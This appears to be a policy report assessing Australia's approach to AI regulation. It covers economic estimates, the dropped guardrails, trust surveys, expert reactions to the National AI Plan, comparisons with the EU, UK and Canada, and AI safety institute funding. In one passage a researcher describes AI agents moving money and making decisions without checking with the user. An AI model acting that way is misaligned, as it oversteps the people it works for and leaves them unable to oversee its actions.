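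The second change is in which savings are counted. Both estimates assume AI cuts the labour needed for a task by 21.5%. Acemoglu counted only the savings on wages. The Commission assumed that in half of cases AI would also save on equipment and office space, which gives the higher figure in the second row.

The sum is 4.3% of one year's GDP, so it is best read as how much larger the economy would be each year by the end of the decade, not as a ten-year total. The Commission called it a back-of-the-envelope estimate with considerable uncertainty. Other studies put the gain in multifactor productivity between 0.5% and 13%, and the bottom of that range would be worth about $26 billion. The estimate could well be too low, since most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier and weaker models. By contrast, The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*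 calls the projections speculative because they assume infrastructure and skills that Australia lacks, and says they leave out the costs of misuse and regulatory failure.

None of these numbers measures the cost of the guardrails. The Commission says in an appendix that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms. That would have required knowing how far the guardrails would reduce AI use. By the Commission's formula, a fall from 70% to 65% in the first row would cost Australia about $8 billion a year. If the guardrails made people trust AI more and the share rose to 75%, Australia would gain about the same amount. The Commission does not estimate how much the guardrails would raise or lower the share. Its evidence that regulation can hurt innovation comes mainly from Europe's general privacy law, which covers far more activity than high-risk AI.

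The guardrails might have cost a small part of the $116 billion or nothing, so it would be a mistake to say that they put that sum at risk. A badly designed version might have cost much more.

### The advice to pause

The interim report advised the government to pause work on the guardrails, Information Age reported. Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could make Australia "fall behind the curve". The government had dropped the guardrails by the time of the final report, in which the Commission asked it to go further and commit to using AI-specific law only as a last resort, when it can't adapt existing frameworks well enough and technology-neutral rules are impractical or too weak.

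Besides its complaint about processes, the Commission had two main objections to the 2024 proposal. It thought the department had ignored what existing or new general laws could do, so some businesses, such as makers of medical devices, would have to meet similar requirements twice. It also objected to treating general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, since the rules could then cover everyday tools such as ChatGPT.

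The Human Technology Institute suggested doing a quick gap analysis while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission replied that the government would then be designing the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other laws. That is a good reason to finish the reviews quickly, but it becomes a weaker reason to wait the longer they take.

The Commission approved of the guardrails as voluntary guidance and noted that larger organisations already followed similar practices. If so, making them compulsory would have cost those organisations less than they feared, though small firms would have had more to do. CPA Australia, an accountants' body, called the Commission's framework sensible but criticised the interim report for including too little on helping small businesses adopt AI, according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*.

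The Commission's reasoning is much more detailed than the industry groups'. But the Treasurer had asked it for reforms that would raise productivity, and its estimate does not include the value of any harm that guardrails might have prevented.

### Whether businesses follow voluntary guidance

The Responsible AI Index 2024, which the National AI Centre commissioned, is the most direct evidence on whether existing law and voluntary guidance are enough. Researchers asked 413 executives responsible for AI in their organisations how responsibly they thought they were using it and which of 38 responsible AI practices they had adopted. Nearly 80% believed they were using AI responsibly, but only about 30% were following the practices.

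Critics can fairly cite this gap as evidence against relying on good intentions. It may be larger than the Index suggests, because the executives were reporting on their own organisations. But the results came out on the same day as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, so they can't show whether the Standard worked. They count more against the 2019 ethics principles, which businesses had had five years to put into practice. Still, the Index doesn't show what the same businesses would have done without the principles, or how many would have complied with a law.

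Voluntary guidance can also put indirect pressure on organisations. The law firm MinterEllison, quoted in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, predicted that organisations would face higher expectations on testing, transparency and oversight even without new legislation. If the forecast is right, it would matter most to firms whose customers or investors ask about these practices.

### Whether distrust slows adoption

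Supporters of regulation often say that people will use AI more if they trust it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. About half of the Australians said they used AI regularly, but only 36% were willing to trust it. Thirty percent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Some 77% thought AI regulation was necessary, and 30% considered current safeguards adequate.

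The results support Goldenfein and colleagues' statement that more than 75% of Australians want AI regulation, but they don't show what kind. Someone who wants regulation might be satisfied by a stronger Privacy Act, and few survey respondents will have a view on technology-neutral drafting.

The study is weaker evidence that distrust holds back adoption, because it recorded attitudes and use at about the same time and so can't show that one caused the other. Australians also use AI a lot despite saying they don't trust it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in the Plan that Australia ranks third in the world for use of Anthropic's Claude, adjusted for population. In an Ipsos survey for Google that the Productivity Commission cites, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, slightly above the average for 21 countries.

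Australian businesses seem to be adopting AI more slowly than their foreign peers, although the Commission describes the comparisons as preliminary. In early 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, against 33% of those with fewer than five. Distrust might explain part of the slower adoption, but so might a lack of money or skills, and the Commission pointed to Australia's generally low business investment.

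### What academics thought of the Plan

The Science Media Centre's collection contains comments from 35 experts, most of them academics. They chose to respond, so the collection is not a representative poll. Many work in business, computing or communications, and only three are in law schools. Several hardly mention regulation. For example, Sean Arisian wrote about water for data centres, and Sue Keay wrote about the lack of public computing power.

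Toby Walsh, one of the most critical of those who did discuss it, asked why the government lets technology companies regulate themselves when it doesn't let drug companies do so. He expected AI to cause new harms that no current law covers. Paul Salmon, who studies how people and technology interact, said existing frameworks and guidelines could not be relied on to manage the risks. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher, compared the Plan to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents can now move money and make decisions without checking with the user.

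The economist Emmanuelle Walkowiak, by contrast, thought businesses should be free to experiment before the government bound them to new rules. Babak Abedin, from Macquarie University's business school, was encouraged by the light-touch stance. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist in Adelaide who disclosed paid consulting work for Google Health, said that strengthening existing systems is often the quickest way to protect people. Farida Akhtar, a finance academic, agreed with the Plan's emphasis on growth but still wanted stronger regulation.

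The three legal academics in the collection were closer to the government's position than the group as a whole. Selvadurai and Bennett Moses supported the government's approach, and Angela Kintominas wanted to protect workers by changing national workplace laws, which is also a way of filling gaps in existing law. But the collection does not include other legal academics such as Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall.

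## How Australia's record compares with the EU, the UK and Canada

Critics compared Australia unfavourably with other countries well before the National AI Plan. In 2023, Information Age said Australia was at risk of falling behind the European Union and China, although the EU's law was still a proposal and China's rules were still a draft.

In early 2026 Toby Walsh warned that without guardrails young Australians could be "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". Bello y Villarino and Fraser, two ADM+S researchers, took up his warning in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (2026) and asked what other governments were doing. They found that the EU had banned some uses of AI but was struggling with its rules for high-risk ones. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had new laws, and the researchers thought governments in the region mainly wanted the power to step in when they saw a need. The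 United States and the UK had no comprehensive law. The researchers thought the UK had taken an even more erratic path than Australia and ended up in a similar place.

The Lowy Institute's commentator was less careful in warning that Australia was putting off regulation while the United States, the EU, the UK and Singapore sped theirs up, and that it could become a "policy-taker" under frameworks written elsewhere. The United States, the UK and Singapore had no comprehensive AI law, and the EU postponed the most relevant part of its own six months after the warning.

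### Binding law

The EU has a general AI law, but the UK and Canada do not. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the final text came out in July 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed the duties on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

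| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on companies that make general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, which the amendment added |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules |

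In December 2026, the EU's bans and its duties for general-purpose models are in force, but its high-risk duties, which most resemble Australia's abandoned guardrails, are not. An employer in Paris that used our CV scanner would not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027, 16 months later than the EU first planned.

The main reason for the delay is that the EU's official technical standards are late. A company that follows them can presume that its high-risk system complies with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Australia could easily have had the same trouble, because assessors under the tenth guardrail would also have needed standards to assess against.

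Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. The amendment was only partly a retreat, because it also tightened the rules on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* points out. Australia was still considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps when it published its Plan.

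Australian law is also changing, in smaller steps. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act that use personal information in automated decisions will have to disclose the kinds of information they use and the kinds of decisions they make, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*. If the Act covers our employer, a rejected applicant could learn from the disclosure that software helps to choose candidates, but not why the scanner rejected her. The Australian rule takes effect about a year before the EU's high-risk duties, although EU privacy law already gives people some rights over automated decisions.

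The UK hasn't passed a general AI law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. For example, companies have no duty to report incidents and the government has no power to halt a release.

Britain's Cabinet Office promised in October, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to explore new protections through a cyber security bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had also tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said independent testing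 before release shouldn't be a legal duty, whereas Australia's government has committed itself to more than that.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, so critics who count it as a law that Australia failed to match are mistaken. Four months before it lapsed, the Australian department had called it the closest model for a standalone AI Act.

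Canada didn't revive it. After an election, the government appointed a new minister for AI, held a 30-day consultation in September 2025 and released a national strategy in June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*. The law firm expects legislation on particular problems, such as deepfakes, rather than a comprehensive AI law. Also in June 2026, the government introduced an online safety bill, partly in response to the risks of chatbots, as the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains. It also introduced a privacy bill, according to Karadeglija's *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026) reported that the government was still consulting on the transparency of AI systems at the end of July.

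Canada's approach is close to Australia's and has drawn similar complaints. DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) reports that experts called the strategy late and found it unclear who in government would be accountable for delivering it.

Australia is behind the EU, South Korea and Japan on binding law, but not behind the UK or Canada. Even the comparison with the EU covers only what companies must do and when. It doesn't show whether AI harmed fewer Europeans than Australians, which would require comparable counts of incidents in each place and some idea of how often regulators enforced their rules.

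### Safety institutes

The criticism is better supported where it concerns institutions. Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing why Australia's AI Safety Institute had so much less money than its peers. Dudley-Nicholson reported the figures in *AI on a budget*, for the news agency AAP. The per-head amounts below assume populations of about 70 million in the UK, 42 million in Canada and 28 million in Australia.

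| | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Founded in 2023 | Launched in November 2024 | Announced in November 2025, still recruiting in March 2026 |
| Work | Tests models and does research | Funds and carries out research, tests models | Tests models and advises government |
| Regulator | No | No | No |
| Reported budget | $120 million a year | $50 million over five years | $29.9 million over four years |
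| Per year | $120 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Per head per year | about $1.70 | about 24 cents | about 27 cents |

The AAP report gives every amount in dollars without naming the currency. The Canadian figure matches the one in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), so it is in Canadian dollars, which are worth roughly the same as Australian ones. The British figure was presumably converted from pounds to Australian dollars. If it is in US dollars, the gap is wider.

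On these figures, Australia planned to spend about as much per person as Canada, so Pocock's comparison was unfair in that respect. Britain spends about six times as much per person as Australia and 16 times as much in total. The total probably matters more, because testing a model costs the same whatever the country's population. Australia also started small, with $3.5 million in the first financial year. The comparison with Canada has since become less favourable to Australia, because Canada's 2026 strategy commits another $50 million to its institute. If Canada spreads that over five years, the institute's annual budget will roughly double.

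However, an institute's funding is a poor measure of how well it protects the public. The British institute tests many of the same models that Australians use. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the institute's finding that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, which is as useful to know in Canberra as in London. An institute's effect on public safety may depend on how well it uses such results and whether ministers act on its warnings, as well as on its budget.

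Australia's late start left it a year behind the Canadian institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) reports that the Canadian institute used that year to award ten research grants in June 2025, start 13 projects with the country's National Research Council on subjects such as deepfake detection and autonomous agents, and sign an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere. But the same note shows that Australia took part in international work. It belonged to the network of national safety institutes and, together with Canada, led the network's research on AI-generated content. The network published its agenda for that research in July 2025, four months before Australia announced an institute.

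In July 2025, Australia had nobody on the expert panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. The UK government's list of members, updated on 4 July, has Australia as "Awaiting nomination". Of the 30 countries on the list, only the Philippines was also awaiting a nomination. The lapse is small, and one day's list doesn't show how long the seat was empty, but it is still hard to excuse because the department already had its shortlist of experts for the AI Advisory Body.

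Ayres told Pocock in reply that the government was setting up the Institute "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", inside the relevant department, and that it would get stronger over time. He is right about the design, since Canada's institute, for example, sits in its industry department.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the UK institute's work but warned that it depends on companies' cooperation. Companies don't have to provide a model before release or disclose an incident, and nothing has to happen if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Muhammad Amir makes the same objection to Australia's approach in his Australian Institute of International Affairs article, arguing that testing doesn't constrain risk unless the tester can delay or refuse a release. Australia copied this weakness from its peers,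 and the regulator it now plans is partly a way to fix it.

### Whether waiting was prudent

The government can also cite the foreign timetables in its defence. If Australia had passed the guardrails in early 2025, it might have based them on a Canadian bill that had just lapsed, or tied them to European duties that the EU then postponed. Businesses would then have paid to prepare for rules that no longer matched anyone else's. As minister, Husic had made a related argument when he said he wanted Australia's rules to fit with those of other countries.

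Canada's experience supports this view better than the EU's. DLA Piper notes that technology companies in Canada had criticised the bill as potentially stricter than the EU's Act, and the new government chose not to bring it back. The EU kept the duties in its Act but delayed them, largely because standards were missing. A government that waits for others to solve that kind of problem may save money, but the delay is not evidence that the rules were wrong.

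Bello y Villarino and Fraser cite a respectable theory in support of waiting, the "dilemma of control", which the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. A government can easily change the rules early on, but it can't yet foresee which ones it will need. By the time it can, changing them is slow and expensive. On this account, waiting makes sense if the government uses the time to learn.

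Australia didn't learn as much as it could have. By the end of 2025 the Productivity Commission knew of only three completed reviews of gaps in existing law. Bello y Villarino and Fraser also found almost no test cases in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. They doubt that the policy gave businesses the certainty ministers promised. Australia abandoned the guardrails in the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency, and they ask whether it would change its policy again if the US government changed in 2028.

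The Lowy commentator also worried about Australia taking rules written elsewhere. Some of this is unavoidable, whether or not Australia legislates, because it makes few of the models it uses. Foreign rules can also benefit Australians. If the company behind our CV scanner also sells it in Europe, for example, it may test the product for bias to satisfy the EU. Australian applicants wouldn't get a European's legal rights, however, and foreign tests can miss local problems. Dana McKay gave Information Age an example in 2023: self-driving cars that companies brought to Australia for trials had trouble with kangaroos.

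Most other countries haven't finished writing their rules on frontier AI, so Australia lost less influence by waiting than the commentator feared. It isn't obvious that Australia had much influence to lose, since Bello y Villarino and Fraser themselves say that it has limited regulatory clout.

Reynolds is more pessimistic about countries without large AI companies. He fears that if Britain alone imposed legal duties, it could lose access to the best models. According to Constantin, British officials also worry that a new regulator could cause the UK institute to lose its early access to American tools. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wants legislation, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

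OpenAI made such a threat in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might leave Europe if the EU passed strict laws. The EU passed its Act and OpenAI stayed, but few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people. Australia is a much smaller market, with less than half the UK's population, and it now plans binding duties of its own. If parliament passes the AI Standards, Reynolds's claim will be tested in Australia before it is tested in Britain.
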